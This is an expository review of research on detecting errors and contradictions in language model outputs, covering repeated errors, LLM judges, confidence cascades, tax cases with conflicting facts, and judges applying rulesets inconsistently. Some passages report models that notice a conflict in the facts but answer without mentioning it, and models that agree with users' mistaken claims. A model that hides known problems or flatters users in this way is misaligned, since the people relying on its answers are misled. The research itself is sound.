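The result for semantic entropy follows almost directly from the definition, because the researchers selected errors on which the samples agree and then tested a detector that measures disagreement. The detector does slightly worse than chance because correct answers sometimes vary between samples, while these errors hardly ever do. The other results are more informative because they show that errors a model repeats are also harder to detect from its word probabilities, its own assessment and its internal activations.

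The last row shows the proposed remedy. A second model reads the question and the answer, a second probe checks that model's activations for signs of error, and the detector takes a weighted average of the two probes' scores. This is meant to help because different models tend to repeat different mistakes. Llama 3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error.

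Part of the gain probably comes from using a stronger model. Llama 3.1-70B is five times the size of Qwen2.5-14B and presumably answers more questions correctly. When Tan and colleagues used Qwen2.5-72B to check the 7-billion-parameter version, the best weighting gave the smaller model's probe zero weight. A second model with only 3 billion parameters still helped, but it only raised the score from 0.825 to between 0.836 and 0.845. The remedy may therefore help the strongest models less, because no stronger model exists to check them.

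### A lower bound on the error rate

Disagreement between answers can prove that some are wrong, while agreement can't prove that any are right. Suppose a question has only one right answer, and a model's answer is wrong with probability *e*. Draw two answers independently, and let *d* be the probability that they differ. Two right answers would be the same, so whenever the answers differ, at least one is wrong. The probability that at least one is wrong is at most *e* + *e*, which gives

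*d* ≤ 2*e*, and therefore *e* ≥ *d*/2

If two answers to the same question differ 40% of the time, the model must be wrong at least 20% of the time. But a model can give the same wrong answer every time, so even perfect agreement puts no upper limit on the error rate.

In the earlier example with clusters of 6, 3 and 1, the answers differ in 27 of the 45 possible pairs, which puts *d* at about 0.6 and the error rate at 0.3 or more. Counting the clusters directly gives a stronger result, because at most six of the ten answers can be right. But the *d*/2 bound needs only two answers per question. Averaged over many questions, half the rate of disagreement is still a lower bound on the average error rate.

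The bound fails if a question has several right answers. For example, two people asked to name a German river can give different answers that are both correct. The bound suits computer programs better, because a task often allows only one correct output for each input. *Incoherence as Oracle-less Measure of Error in LLM-Based Code Generation* (Valentin, Madadi and colleagues, 2026) proves the bound for this case, where *d* is the probability that two generated programs give different outputs on a randomly chosen input.

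Researchers tested 16 models on two sets of short Python tasks, MBPP and HumanEval. Each model wrote ten programs per task, which the researchers ran on 1,000 generated inputs. Among the tasks where the programs made errors, disagreement between their outputs revealed a problem in 69% on MBPP and 66% on HumanEval. If each input has only one correct output, disagreement always means that at least one program is wrong. Ranking the models by how often their programs disagreed gave nearly the same order as ranking them by how often they failed (rank correlations of 0.92 and 0.94).

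The bound is a very loose estimate of the error rate. On MBPP, the average disagreement was 12%, which implies an error rate of at least 6%, but the actual rate was 30%.

More varied samples reveal more errors. When Valentin and colleagues raised GPT-4o's temperature from 0.2 to 1, the detection rate on MBPP rose from 54% to 81%. Some of the self-consistent errors that Tan and colleagues found at temperature 0.5 might also have varied at a higher temperature. Writing 50 programs per task instead of 10 raised the rate from 72% to 81%, but increased the cost from about $9 to $44.

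Even when no two programs disagreed, the average error rate was 19% on MBPP and 5% on HumanEval. Some of the MBPP errors may come from ambiguous task descriptions, which a model can interpret the same way every time without matching the reference solution.

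## Language model judges tested on labelled contradictions

Comparing repeated answers shows whether a model's answers are consistent across runs. A language model judge can check a single text for conflicting claims, which embeddings can't do. Liu and colleagues collected 1,646 texts already labelled for internal contradictions and tested six models on them. Five were decision models (jev, d1, clef, pplx and gpt-6-luna), which return a probability for each of two labels but no text. The sixth, gpt-6-sol, can generate text, but the researchers asked it only for a verdict and its own probability estimates.

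All six judges used the same criterion: a text is faulty if any two parts of it are incompatible, or if its conclusion conflicts with its own premises or calculations. A factual error alone doesn't make a text faulty.

### Sources of the test texts

ContraDoc supplied 891 of the texts, 449 of them contradictory. Li, Raheja and Kumar (2023), in *Understanding Self-Contradictions in Documents with Large Language Models*, built this dataset from news articles, Wikipedia pages and stories, as follows:

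1. GPT-4 picked out statements in a document and wrote a contradictory version of each.
2. A program either inserted the new statement and left the original in place, or replaced the original with it.
3. Automatic filters discarded edits that made the text read unnaturally.
4. Two annotators checked each edited document, and the researchers reviewed disputed cases.

In one of the resulting documents, a novel comes from both a promise to a dying man and a bet between two friends. The final set has 178 documents with an inserted sentence and 271 with a replaced one. The 442 consistent documents are either unedited texts, which the researchers assumed had no contradictions, or edited texts in which both annotators found none.

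The other 755 texts are chains of reasoning steps written by GPT-3-era models. *ROSCOE* (Golovneva, Chen and colleagues, 2022) collected them to test automatic scores for reasoning. The models were solving arithmetic problems, answering questions about short passages and everyday situations, or explaining whether one sentence follows from another. Expert annotators marked the errors and labelled 89 chains as containing a clear contradiction. Nobody planted these errors, but the models that made them are now very old.

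### What the judges caught

The table compares balanced accuracy on logical inconsistency with the other four types of error that Liu and colleagues tested.

| Type of error | gpt-6-sol | Best decision model | Weakest decision model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict with known facts | 81.6% | 78.9% (pplx) | 67.8% (d1) |
| Invented or unsupported facts | 82.0% | 82.7% (gpt-6-luna) | 70.5% (d1) |
| Conflict with a source, or no support from it | 82.7% | 82.7% (pplx) | 64.0% (gpt-6-luna) |
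| Logical inconsistency | 77.1% | 73.3% (pplx) | 58.5% (d1) |
| Violated instructions | 78.9% | 71.1% (pplx) | 54.2% (gpt-6-luna) |

Logical inconsistency was the hardest type for gpt-6-sol and the second hardest for the best decision model. This comparison is rough because its texts come from different datasets than those for the other types, and may differ in difficulty for reasons unrelated to the type.

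On logical inconsistency, the judges mostly erred by missing contradictions.

| Judge | Missed in ContraDoc | Missed in ROSCOE | False positives in ContraDoc | False positives in ROSCOE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-6-sol | 31% | 63% | 13% | 7% |
| pplx | 45% | 58% | 5% | 7% |
| jev | 49% | 81% | 14% | 4% |
| gpt-6-luna | 56% | 70% | 8% | 8% |
| clef | 73% | 62% | 1% | 9% |
| d1 | 81% | 76% | 2% | 4% |

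Pooling the two datasets exaggerates gpt-6-sol's lead over pplx. It scores 2.7 points higher than pplx on ContraDoc and 2 points lower on ROSCOE, but 3.9 points higher on the pooled data. ContraDoc supplies 83% of the contradictory texts and ROSCOE supplies 60% of the consistent ones, so the pooled score mostly reflects how many contradictions each judge misses on ContraDoc and how many false positives it gives on ROSCOE. gpt-6-sol misses fewer contradictions on ContraDoc, and the two judges are equal on false positives on ROSCOE. Averaging the two datasets' scores instead gives both judges about 71%.

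### Inserted sentences, replaced sentences and doubtful labels

On ContraDoc, contradictions were much harder to detect when the contradictory sentence had replaced the original than when it had been inserted alongside it. The share caught fell from 93% for insertions to 53% for replacements with gpt-6-sol, and from 91% to 32% with pplx. An insertion leaves the original statement in the document, but a replacement removes it, so the new sentence conflicts only with what the rest of the document implies. For example, if "Zully never donated her kidney" replaces the claim that she did, a judge has to notice that later passages make sense only if she had the operation.

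Pplx finds direct conflicts nearly as well as gpt-6-sol, at less than 1% of the cost. Part of gpt-6-sol's 21-point lead on replaced sentences probably comes from its tendency to flag more text in general, since its false positive rate on ContraDoc is also 8 points higher.

Some replaced sentences may not produce a contradiction. In one of Li, Raheja and Kumar's examples, a rescue team that searched for a boy "worriedly" is changed to one that searched "happily", which may be strange but is not impossible once the original sentence is gone. Another example moves a road from New York to California, and they note that confirming such a conflict takes outside knowledge. A judge following Liu and colleagues' criterion could reasonably call both documents consistent, and its answers would be scored as two misses on the benchmark. The annotators saw the original statement highlighted along with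 the new one, so they may have accepted some conflicts that a reader of only the edited document couldn't find.

The scores by contradiction type fit this explanation. Gpt-6-sol caught 90% of contradictions involving negation or numbers but only 40% of those involving opinions or emotions.

ROSCOE has a similar problem. Liu and colleagues point out that its contradiction label also covers incoherent reasoning. On arithmetic chains, gpt-6-sol reached a balanced accuracy of 84%, but on the other three kinds of task it scored between 48% and 61%. Because gpt-6-sol is a capable judge and the texts are short, scores this close to chance probably mean that it is using a different definition of contradiction from the annotators'. The samples are also small, with 89 contradictions across the four tasks.

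If some labels are wrong, even a perfect judge would score below 100%. For example, if a fifth of the texts labelled contradictory were consistent, it would score (80% + 100%) / 2 = 90%. The true share of mislabelled texts is unknown, so gpt-6-sol's 77.1% is best read as agreement with these labels, and its real accuracy could well be higher.

Agreement with the labels can also overstate a judge's ability, because a judge can correctly flag a document as contradictory without finding the right conflict. Tan, Zhang and colleagues argue in *Improved Evidence Extraction and Metrics for Document Inconsistency Detection with LLMs* (2026) that a detector is of little help if it labels documents correctly but can't point to the conflicting sentences. When Li, Raheja and Kumar asked models to quote their evidence in 2023, GPT-4 quoted the altered sentence in 93% of the contradictory documents it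 had flagged, but GPT-3.5 did so in only 41%. Liu and colleagues' judges didn't quote any evidence, so some of their correct answers may have been lucky guesses.

Gpt-6-sol's balanced accuracy of 77.7% on ContraDoc is still a large improvement on 2023, when GPT-4 answered a plain yes-or-no question correctly for 53.8% of the documents. People also find the task hard. When Li, Raheja and Kumar gave fresh readers 150 documents with nothing highlighted, the readers flagged 27 of the 75 contradictory documents and 10 of the 75 consistent ones, a balanced accuracy of about 61%.

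### Calibration and error ranking

If a judge's confidence showed which verdicts were wrong, its misses would matter less, because someone could recheck the doubtful ones. Liu and colleagues measured calibration with the expected calibration error (ECE), using ten bins:

ECE = Σₘ (|*B*ₘ| / *n*) × |acc(*B*ₘ) − conf(*B*ₘ)|

Here *B*ₘ is the set of verdicts in bin *m*, *n* is the number of verdicts, acc is the share of a bin's verdicts that are right, and conf is their average confidence. Suppose a judge gives 600 verdicts at 95% confidence, of which 510 (85%) are right, and 400 at 65% confidence, of which 240 (60%) are right. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08.

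The five decision models had an average expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.136 on logical inconsistency, and their confidence exceeded their accuracy by 13 percentage points. The gap for conflicts with a source was 7 points. A correct verdict on logical inconsistency had higher confidence than a wrong one about 70% of the time, where 50% is chance.

Gpt-6-sol's confidence was even less useful than the decision models'. Across all five types of error, it gave at least 90% confidence to 88% of its verdicts. A reviewer who rechecked only the verdicts below 90% would miss 69% of its mistakes. The comparison isn't exact, because gpt-6-sol stated its probabilities on request, whereas the decision models return theirs through a built-in interface.

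### Confidence cascades

A confidence cascade passes the texts on which a judge's verdicts are least confident to another judge. Liu and colleagues built cascades of three decision models, ordered from most to least accurate on the type of error in question. The first model passes on a set share of the texts, from 0% to 50%, and the second passes on a set share of those it receives, in the same range. The researchers tried all 36 combinations of shares.

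For factual errors and conflicts with a source, the best cascades scored 0.6 to 2.6 points higher than gpt-6-sol at 1% to 3% of its cost. For logical inconsistency, passing any share of cases on from pplx to another model lowered the score, so the best cascade was equivalent to using pplx alone.

The models often misjudge the same texts, which limits how much adding a second model can help. Pplx and gpt-6-sol both misjudged half of the texts that at least one of them got wrong, compared with 13% for conflicts with a source. Pplx's overlap with each of the other decision models was slightly higher. Even a cascade that sent gpt-6-sol exactly the texts that pplx had misjudged would therefore correct less than half of pplx's errors.

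A much stronger second judge might do better. Li, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *JEV-as-a-Judge*, had jev choose the better of two responses and sent its uncertain verdicts to GPT-6 Astra, a more expensive model run at a low reasoning setting. Jev scored close to Astra where the text alone was enough to reach a verdict, but 7 to 28 points lower on expert knowledge, code, mathematics and logic puzzles, where a judge has to work out the answer.

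With a threshold fixed in advance, the cascade sent 31% of 1,610 pairs to Astra and was 0.9 points more accurate than Astra alone, at 41% of the price. On two new, harder sets, where jev trailed Astra by 14 points, the cascade matched Astra's accuracy but sent it 74% of the pairs and saved only a quarter of the cost. Finding contradictions is probably more like these harder sets, since jev missed so many contradictions.

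In *CLASH*, Sami, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested a cascade on a system that searches collections of workplace policies for contradictions, meaning clauses that no employee could follow at the same time. Rechecking only the system's low-confidence verdicts did not improve its F1 score, which combines the share of real contradictions found with the share of flagged pairs that are real. Adding the cascade changed the score from 0.840 to 0.837 on a local government's policies and from 0.869 to 0.672 on a university's regulations.

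### More reasoning and more context

Gpt-6-sol took about two seconds per text, so its score is weak evidence about judges that reason at length. There is less evidence on those judges, and it comes mostly from weaker models. *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026) tested sixteen models with downloadable weights on chains of premises, some of which were inconsistent. All five small models trained only to follow instructions scored zero at detecting the inconsistency, and two larger ones did almost as badly. Models trained to reason before answering did better, so training mattered more than size, but none of them reached 95%.

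The models that failed seem to have continued the chain as if nothing were wrong. Part of the problem may be how they interpreted the task. *Solving versus Verifying* (2026) examines the difference between asking a model to solve a problem and asking it to check one.

Reading a text several times also seems to help. Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Imitation*, inserted 1,164 contradictions into copies of 257 AI conference papers and had automatic reviewers write reports on them. Their system outlines the paper, reads it closely for weaknesses, and then writes the review. With four reviews per paper, it caught over 70% of contradictions in a paper's main claims, about four times as many as the next best system. Much of this advantage came from using a Claude model where the others used GPT models. But their system still did considerably better than a simpler one using the same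 Claude model.

Accuracy fell when Sami and colleagues gave their judges search tools or had several judges debate. Showing the judge the five clauses on either side of each suspect clause worked better. On the local government's policies, this cut GPT-5.1's false positives from 29 to 5, and it still found 76 of the 100 contradictions, down from 81. The surrounding text often contained an exception that resolved the apparent conflict.

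The researchers also asked two other models to list every contradiction in a whole policy document. These models found over 90% of the contradictions, but fewer than 14% of the conflicts they listed were real. Liu and colleagues' judges, by contrast, missed many contradictions but raised few false alarms. Both the models and the prompts differed, and asking a model to list contradictions may encourage it to report some that aren't real.

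### Inserted and natural contradictions

Most of these tests use contradictions that someone wrote for the purpose. Sami and colleagues cite a review of 46 studies of conflicting regulations, in which 87% of the conflict cases were synthetic. Inserted contradictions are convenient because the answer is known, but they may be easier to find than natural ones. People who rated 50 of Teo and colleagues' insertions judged that 34% didn't flow from the surrounding sentences, which could make them stand out.

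Teo and colleagues also ran the reviewers on papers that had been withdrawn by their authors because of a real error. The team's own system, which had caught most of the contradictions inserted into main claims, now raised a concern similar to the authors' stated reason in 26% of cases and matched it exactly in 16%. The other systems did worse. The change from inserted to natural errors explains at most part of this drop. Most of the withdrawn papers are in theoretical mathematics and physics, while the reviewers were designed for machine learning papers. Also, a flaw in a proof isn't necessarily a contradiction, and some authors described their mistake too vaguely for any reviewer to match.

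Golovneva and colleagues found a similar pattern in 2022. One group of their scores uses embeddings to compare reasoning steps with the problem statement. These scores had a rank correlation of 0.76 to 1.00, depending on the dataset, with errors inserted by a program, and 0.34 to 0.58 with errors that annotators found in the models' own reasoning. The size of the drop is uncertain because these are the best results over several kinds of error and the two groups of datasets contain different problems.

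Natural contradictions are also rare, which makes false positives a bigger problem. Sami and colleagues wrote the contradictions in their two policy benchmarks, and about 90% of the pairs that GPT-5.1 flagged there were real. They then ran the system on unedited US Department of Defense personnel policies, where only two of 30 candidate pairs were real conflicts. The share of correct flags would fall sharply in a collection with few contradictions even if the judge's error rates stayed the same, so this result doesn't prove that natural contradictions are harder to recognize.

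The system also found three contradictions in the university's regulations that nobody had planted. In one, two policies require different forms for the same discrimination report. The real policies have no labels, so the number of contradictions it missed is unknown. The WikiCollide dataset, from *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models* (2025), might help to measure such misses. It contains inconsistencies identified in the English Wikipedia, but its task is to find conflicts across a whole encyclopedia rather than within one text.

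## Tax cases with conflicting facts: solving compared with checking

The judges in the tests above were told to look for contradictions, but a model working out someone's tax bill usually is not, even though the facts it receives may conflict. In *Solving versus Verifying*, Sadowski and Chudziak gave models the same faulty tax cases twice, once to solve and once to check.

### Alice and Bob's tax return

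In one case, Alice earned $39,212 in 2017 and her husband Bob had no income. They file their taxes separately, and Alice owes $6,621. Sadowski and Chudziak added the sentence "Alice and Bob file jointly in 2017" but kept the statement that they file separately. GPT-5 mini still answered $6,621.

A couple can't file both jointly and separately for the same year, and the choice changes their tax bill. *DeonticBench* (Dou, Brena and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the joint rates from the same tax rules as 15% on the first $36,900 and 28% on the next part. Filing jointly without deductions, Alice and Bob would owe $5,535 + 0.28 × ($39,212 − $36,900), or about $6,182, and deductions would lower that. The model's answer is therefore right only if the added sentence is false, but the output contains no warning of this.

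When the researchers asked GPT-5 mini to check the same text, it reported a contradiction and identified the two conflicting statements. A solver could also detect the contradiction, once someone had translated both statements and the relevant tax rule into formulas.

### How the test worked

The cases come from SARA, a public dataset of short tax problems. Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2023) explain in *OpenAI Cribbed Our Tax Example, But Can GPT-4 Really Do Tax?* that they cut nine sections of the US tax code down to about 16 pages and removed the ambiguities, so the answers differ from those under real tax law. OpenAI used one of the cases to introduce GPT-4 in 2023. The model's answer of $10,597.68 matched the dataset, but the tax under real law would have been $6,216.72.

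Sadowski and Chudziak started with 91 clean cases and made two kinds of faulty ones:

- 78 cases lack a number needed for the calculation, such as Alice's income.
- 108 cases contain an added sentence that conflicts with a stated fact. The conflict concerns marital status in 49 cases, filing status in 38, and dependents in 21.

To solve a case, a model had to return a dollar amount, or "null" if the facts didn't determine the answer. To check a case, it received the same rules, facts and question, but only had to identify whether a fact was missing, two facts conflicted, or neither. Each of the six models did both tasks three times. All six now have successors, which may behave differently.

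An answer counted as right if it was within 10% of the correct amount. Four models solved 89% to 97% of the clean cases. The other two, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, did far worse, perhaps because they answered without reasoning first and the required format left no room for arithmetic. Even the accurate models would score lower under a stricter test. When Dou and colleagues selected 35 hard SARA cases and allowed an error of only $1, the best of eight general-purpose models scored 44.4%.

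### What the models did with contradictions

| Model | Clean cases solved | Contradictory cases: no answer when solving | Contradictory cases: clean-case answer when solving | Contradictory cases: flagged when checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 96.7% | 1.2% | 74.7% | 77.2% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 93.4% | 14.8% | 63.3% | 75.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 91.6% | 4.6% | 76.2% | 79.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 89.4% | 0.0% | 67.6% | 83.0% |
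| GPT-5.2 | 29.7% | 7.4% | 22.5% | 68.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 17.9% | 43.2% | 7.4% | 77.2% |

When solving the contradictory cases, the four accurate models abstained on at most 15% of them, and in 63% to 76% they gave the same answer as if the added sentence weren't there. When checking for contradictions, they flagged 75% to 83% of these cases.

The models seem to have calculated their answers rather than memorized them, even though the dataset has been public since 2020. When a necessary number was missing, they gave the original answer at most 1.3% of the time.

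Sadowski and Chudziak also use the missing-fact cases to argue that the models' failure is specific to contradictions. Models rarely gave the original answer when a fact was missing, but this doesn't support the argument, because a model can hardly reproduce a tax bill without knowing the income. Abstention rates are a fairer comparison. The accurate models abstained on 27% to 92% of cases with a missing fact, more often than on contradictions but far from reliably. This comparison is also confounded, because the missing facts were all numbers and the contradictions all concerned categories such as marital status.

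Some of the contradictions the models missed when checking may not be contradictions. The accurate models flagged 95% to 97% of conflicts over filing status but only 30% to 59% of those over dependents. In a typical conflict over dependents, someone has a child but no dependents. Both can be true, because a child counts as a dependent only if the child meets tests of age, residence and support. Without the conflicts over dependents, the four models' detection rates rise to between 86% and 89%.

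### Why the question matters

The same model, given the same facts, caught most contradictions when checking but few when solving, so a low detection rate while solving doesn't show that a model can't recognize the conflict. The model may have overlooked the conflict, or recognized it and settled on one version of the facts. Sadowski and Chudziak collected only the final number or "null", so their results can't distinguish these explanations.

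Some evidence for the second one comes from mathematics. *Don't Take the Premise for Granted* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) inserted contradictions and other errors into 1,200 problems. In one, the yarn Mariah uses is given both as a quarter of a 364-yard skein and as 182 yards, which is half a skein. DeepSeek-R1 went over the conflict repeatedly in its reasoning, but its final answer used the 182 yards without mentioning the conflict. Across the whole test, o4-mini reported the errors in 4.0% of cases when asked only to solve the problem, and in 74.2% when the prompt told it to check for errors.

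A separate check may not be necessary. In *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks* (2025), researchers gave models contradictory descriptions of where places lie relative to each other. The prompt asked how two places were related but let the model reply that the descriptions were inconsistent. With that option, o4-mini recognized the contradiction in 99% of 380 cases, while GPT-4o, which doesn't reason before answering, did so in 15%. These tasks are too different from the tax cases to compare the rates directly, but an obvious experiment would be to tell the tax models to return "null" if any facts conflict. Sadowski and Chudziak's solving prompt mentioned only the case where the facts don't determine an answer, and a model that has picked one version of the facts can still reach one.

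### The contradiction gate

Sadowski and Chudziak instead turned the check into a "contradiction gate". The system solves the case as before, calls the same model once more to check the facts, and withholds the answer if the check reports a contradiction.

| Model | Contradictory cases with no answer | Clean cases wrongly flagged | Clean accuracy lost (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 77.2% | 5.5% | 5.1 |
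| Qwen3.7-Plus | 77.8% | 0.7% | 0.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 79.9% | 0.0% | 0.0 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 83.0% | 4.4% | 4.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 70.7% | 0.0% | 0.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 78.4% | 4.4% | 0.0 |

The gate raised abstention on contradictory cases to between 70% and 83%, and lowered accuracy on clean cases by at most 5.1 points. A false flag lowers accuracy only if the withheld answer was correct. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had false flags but lost no accuracy, because its answers to those cases were already wrong.

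The gate ignores reports of missing facts because it would otherwise withhold most of the good answers. The models reported a missing fact in 80% of the clean cases, often because the text didn't mention something like age or blindness that can affect a tax bill.

Comparing repeated answers worked less well than the gate. If the system had withheld an answer whenever a model's three attempts at solving a case disagreed, it would have caught only 11% to 35% of the contradictions for the accurate models, and withheld 3% to 14% of answers to clean cases. However, four of the six models ran at temperature 0, so more varied samples might have revealed more contradictions.

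### How many flags would be right

The study had more contradictory cases than clean ones, which is unlikely in practice. Suppose that one case in 100 is contradictory, and that the gate flags 80% of contradictory cases and 5% of sound ones. Out of 10,000 cases, 100 are contradictory, and the gate flags 80 of them. It also flags 495 of the 9,900 sound cases. The share of flags that are right is

80 / (80 + 495) ≈ 14%

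With the study's mix of 108 contradictory and 91 clean cases, about 95% of the cases the same gate flags would be contradictory. If only one case in ten were contradictory, that share would fall to 64%.

When contradictions are rare, reducing false flags helps much more than catching more contradictions. In the example with one contradictory case in 100, catching every contradiction would raise the share of correct flags only from 14% to 17%, while cutting the false positive rate from 5% to 1% would raise it to 45%.

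Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5.2 flagged none of the 91 clean cases, but that is too few cases to establish a very low false-flag rate. A model that wrongly flagged 3% of clean cases would still have about a 6% chance of flagging none of the 91. If that model also detected 80% of conflicts, and 1% of cases contained one, only 21% of its flags would be correct.

Whether 14% is good enough depends on what happens to the flagged returns. Asking 575 clients to confirm a detail is probably reasonable if it catches 80 contradictory returns. But an automated service that refused to answer for every flagged return would turn away 495 people with nothing wrong in their returns.

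### When a model checks itself

Using one model for both tasks shows that the difference comes from the task, but the model may make related mistakes in both, as Claude Sonnet 4.6 seems to. It abstained on 43% of the contradictory cases while solving and flagged 77% while checking. If its misses in the two tasks were unrelated, the gate would have stopped about 87% of the contradictions, but it stopped only 78%. So the model rarely abstained on the contradictions that its check missed. Some of those may not have been real contradictions, in which case answering was reasonable. For Qwen3.7-Plus and GPT-5.2, the results are close to what unrelated misses would produce. The other three models abstained too rarely while solving for this comparison to be informative.

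A checker's mistakes can be related to the solver's, which is a known problem when models check answers. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, tested 37 models with downloadable weights on tasks including logic puzzles, mathematics and factual questions. They measured the gain from checking as the accuracy of the answers a checker accepted minus the solver's overall accuracy. If a solver is right 60% of the time and 75% of the accepted answers are right, the gain is 15 percentage points. Models gained least from checking their own answers and most from a checker in a different model family. Models that solved problems more accurately were also more likely, when checking, to accept wrong answers from themselves or their own family.

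The gate might be less prone to this because it checks the facts without seeing the answer, so the model's own solution can't influence the check. Sadowski and Chudziak leave testing a different model as the checker for future work.

### Agreement between writing and evaluating

Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, examined more generally whether a model applies a concept the same way when it writes something and when it evaluates it. They asked a model to produce a text with some property, then asked the same model in a new prompt whether the text had that property. In one of their 12 tests, for example, the model gives a correct answer with deliberately incomplete reasoning and then has to say whether the reasoning is incomplete. They ran 3,951 tests on ten models, covering 491 concepts, and corrected the results for guessing:

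agreement = (*p* − *p*₀) / (1 − *p*₀)

Here *p* is the share of tests in which the evaluation matched the original request, and *p*₀ is the share expected by chance. On a yes-or-no test, a match rate of 90% gives (0.9 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.8. The models usually recognized their own examples of a concept, with an average score of 0.89. On incomplete reasoning they averaged −0.08, slightly worse than guessing.

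A mismatch shows that something went wrong, but not where. For example, a model asked for incomplete reasoning might write a complete explanation by mistake and then correctly call it complete.

Mancoridis and Hitzig also measured how often each model repeated 215 medical mistakes that clinicians had confirmed. Models with higher agreement repeated more of them, even after adjusting for scores on medical exam questions. An increase of 0.2 in agreement was associated with about 25% higher odds of repeating a mistake.

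One possible reason is that a consistent model has the same misconceptions when it reviews an answer as when it writes one. If it has the misconception that medical advice is complete without saying when to call an ambulance, it may both write such advice and approve it. The errors that models repeat across samples, discussed above, pose the same problem. The tax gate works only because the models are inconsistent, accepting the facts when they solve a case and rejecting them when they check it.

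But the medical data are weak evidence for this explanation. Mancoridis and Hitzig found the link only when comparing models, so it rests on about ten models that differ in many other ways. Within a single model, higher agreement on a concept didn't predict more mistakes involving it. Once the analysis accounted for results from the same model being related, the link was statistically significant only if the test of incomplete reasoning was included. That test fits the explanation badly, because a model scores well on it by recognizing that its own reasoning is incomplete, which should help it catch omissions in medical advice.

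A tendency to say yes could also produce the link. In ten of the 12 tests, the consistent reply is always "yes", so a model that agreed with everything would get a perfect score on those ten. It might also agree with a heart patient who blames chest tightness on anxiety, which is how one of the confirmed mistakes began.

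## Judging one rule at a time compared with judging a whole ruleset

A parent asked a chatbot whether melatonin was safe for their 10-year-old, and wanted a yes or no without a lecture about consulting doctors. The chatbot replied that melatonin was generally safe for short-term use, gave a typical dose, and added that in the parent's place it would probably try it for a few weeks. In *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026) had Claude Haiku 5.5 check this reply for rule violations. Given only the rule "Provide information without giving regulated advice", Haiku judged that the reply broke it, but given 57 rules including that one, it judged that the reply broke none of them.

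They call this multi-rule inconsistency. It matters because developers use both methods. According to *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026), it is common to check each criterion in a separate call. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard* describes tests in which a classifier received several policies at once, which takes fewer calls. If the two methods disagree, switching between them to save money may also change the verdicts.

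### The maximum criterion

To compare the methods, Liao and colleagues score "yes, this breaks the rule" as 1, "unsure" as ½ and "no" as 0. They assume that breaking any rule breaks the ruleset, which gives

verdict on the ruleset = max(verdicts on its rules)

For example, if a judge's verdicts on three rules are "no", "unsure" and "no", its verdict on the ruleset should be "unsure". If any of the three is "yes", the ruleset verdict should be "yes". A judge is inconsistent on a scenario whenever its verdict on the ruleset differs from the one implied by its verdicts on the individual rules.

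The verdicts on the right-hand side can come from separate calls, in which the judge sees one rule at a time. They can also come from the same call as the overall verdict, in which the judge sees all the rules together and writes a verdict on each before giving the overall one.

When a judge flags a reply under one rule in a separate call but clears it under the full ruleset, it may have applied the rule more leniently alongside the others, or it may have flagged the violation again and then combined its verdicts wrongly. Judges' overall verdicts almost always equalled the maximum of the individual verdicts they had written in the same call, so they were combining verdicts correctly. Their verdicts on individual rules must therefore have changed between the separate calls and the full-ruleset call.

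This argument applies only to the prompt that required a list of verdicts and explained how to combine them. When the prompt asked only for an overall verdict, some judges skipped rules, which may explain part of their inconsistency.

### Results for six judges

The rules were one-line versions of those in OpenAI's Model Spec, the document that sets out how OpenAI wants its models to behave. Liao and colleagues tested six judges on 500 scenarios, each with a user's prompt and a chatbot's reply. About a third of the scenarios came from real conversations, and the rest came from a catalogue of unexpected AI behaviour and a set of prompts designed to stress-test model specifications. They made every call five times, so checking the 57 rules separately took 57 × 500 × 5 = 142,500 calls per judge, before counting any other calls.

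The judges were inconsistent on roughly 10% to 30% of scenarios with two randomly chosen rules, and on 40% to 80% with all 57. Depending on the judge, 65% to 79% of the rules had a significantly different violation rate when judged in the full ruleset than in separate calls, and the full-ruleset rate was almost always lower.

Many of the largest shifts were on style rules, such as "Be concise and conversational" and "Be warm". But all six judges also became more lenient about "No other objectives", which forbids a model from pursuing goals it wasn't given. Liao and colleagues report lenient shifts on 15 of the 20 "root" rules, which no developer or user can override. Judgments on some other root rules, such as the ban on sexual content involving minors, didn't change significantly, probably because almost no scenario tested those rules.

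One possible cause is that judges reason less about each rule when there are many. Gemma-4-31B wrote about 1,600 tokens (words or pieces of words) of reasoning per ruleset, or about 28 per rule. In another scenario, a chatbot told a woman who felt "a bit buzzed" to take over driving from her drunker husband. When GPT-OSS-120B judged this reply against only the rule on encouraging illicit behaviour, it reasoned for several paragraphs and flagged a violation. When given all 57 rules, it wrote two short sentences about that rule and concluded that the reply encouraged safe behaviour.

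However, inattention can't explain every case. When Gemma judged a strict diet plan against the full ruleset, it returned to the rule on regulated advice several times and still cleared the reply. A halo effect, in which a good overall impression raises each separate rating, may also contribute. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) gives this as a reason to judge criteria separately. Prompt length alone is probably not the cause, because *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) found that longer, more detailed grading prompts made judges stricter.

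### Accumulated false flags

The maximum could itself produce some of the growth with ruleset size. Suppose that, under each rule, separate calls wrongly flag 2% of innocent scenarios, independently of the other rules. The chance that 57 calls produce at least one false flag is

1 − 0.98⁵⁷ ≈ 68%

With two rules it is only 4%. A judge that correctly cleared every innocent scenario when shown the full ruleset would still count as inconsistent on 68% of them.

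The per-rule shifts partly answer this objection because each one compares violation rates for a single rule, so false flags on different rules can't add up. If errors were equally common in both settings, the shifts would be as likely to go one way as the other, but nearly all of them went toward leniency. The other rules in the prompt therefore do affect the verdicts. But small shifts on each rule can add up to a large inconsistency rate, so a rate of 40% to 80% doesn't mean judges read a typical rule differently in that share of scenarios.

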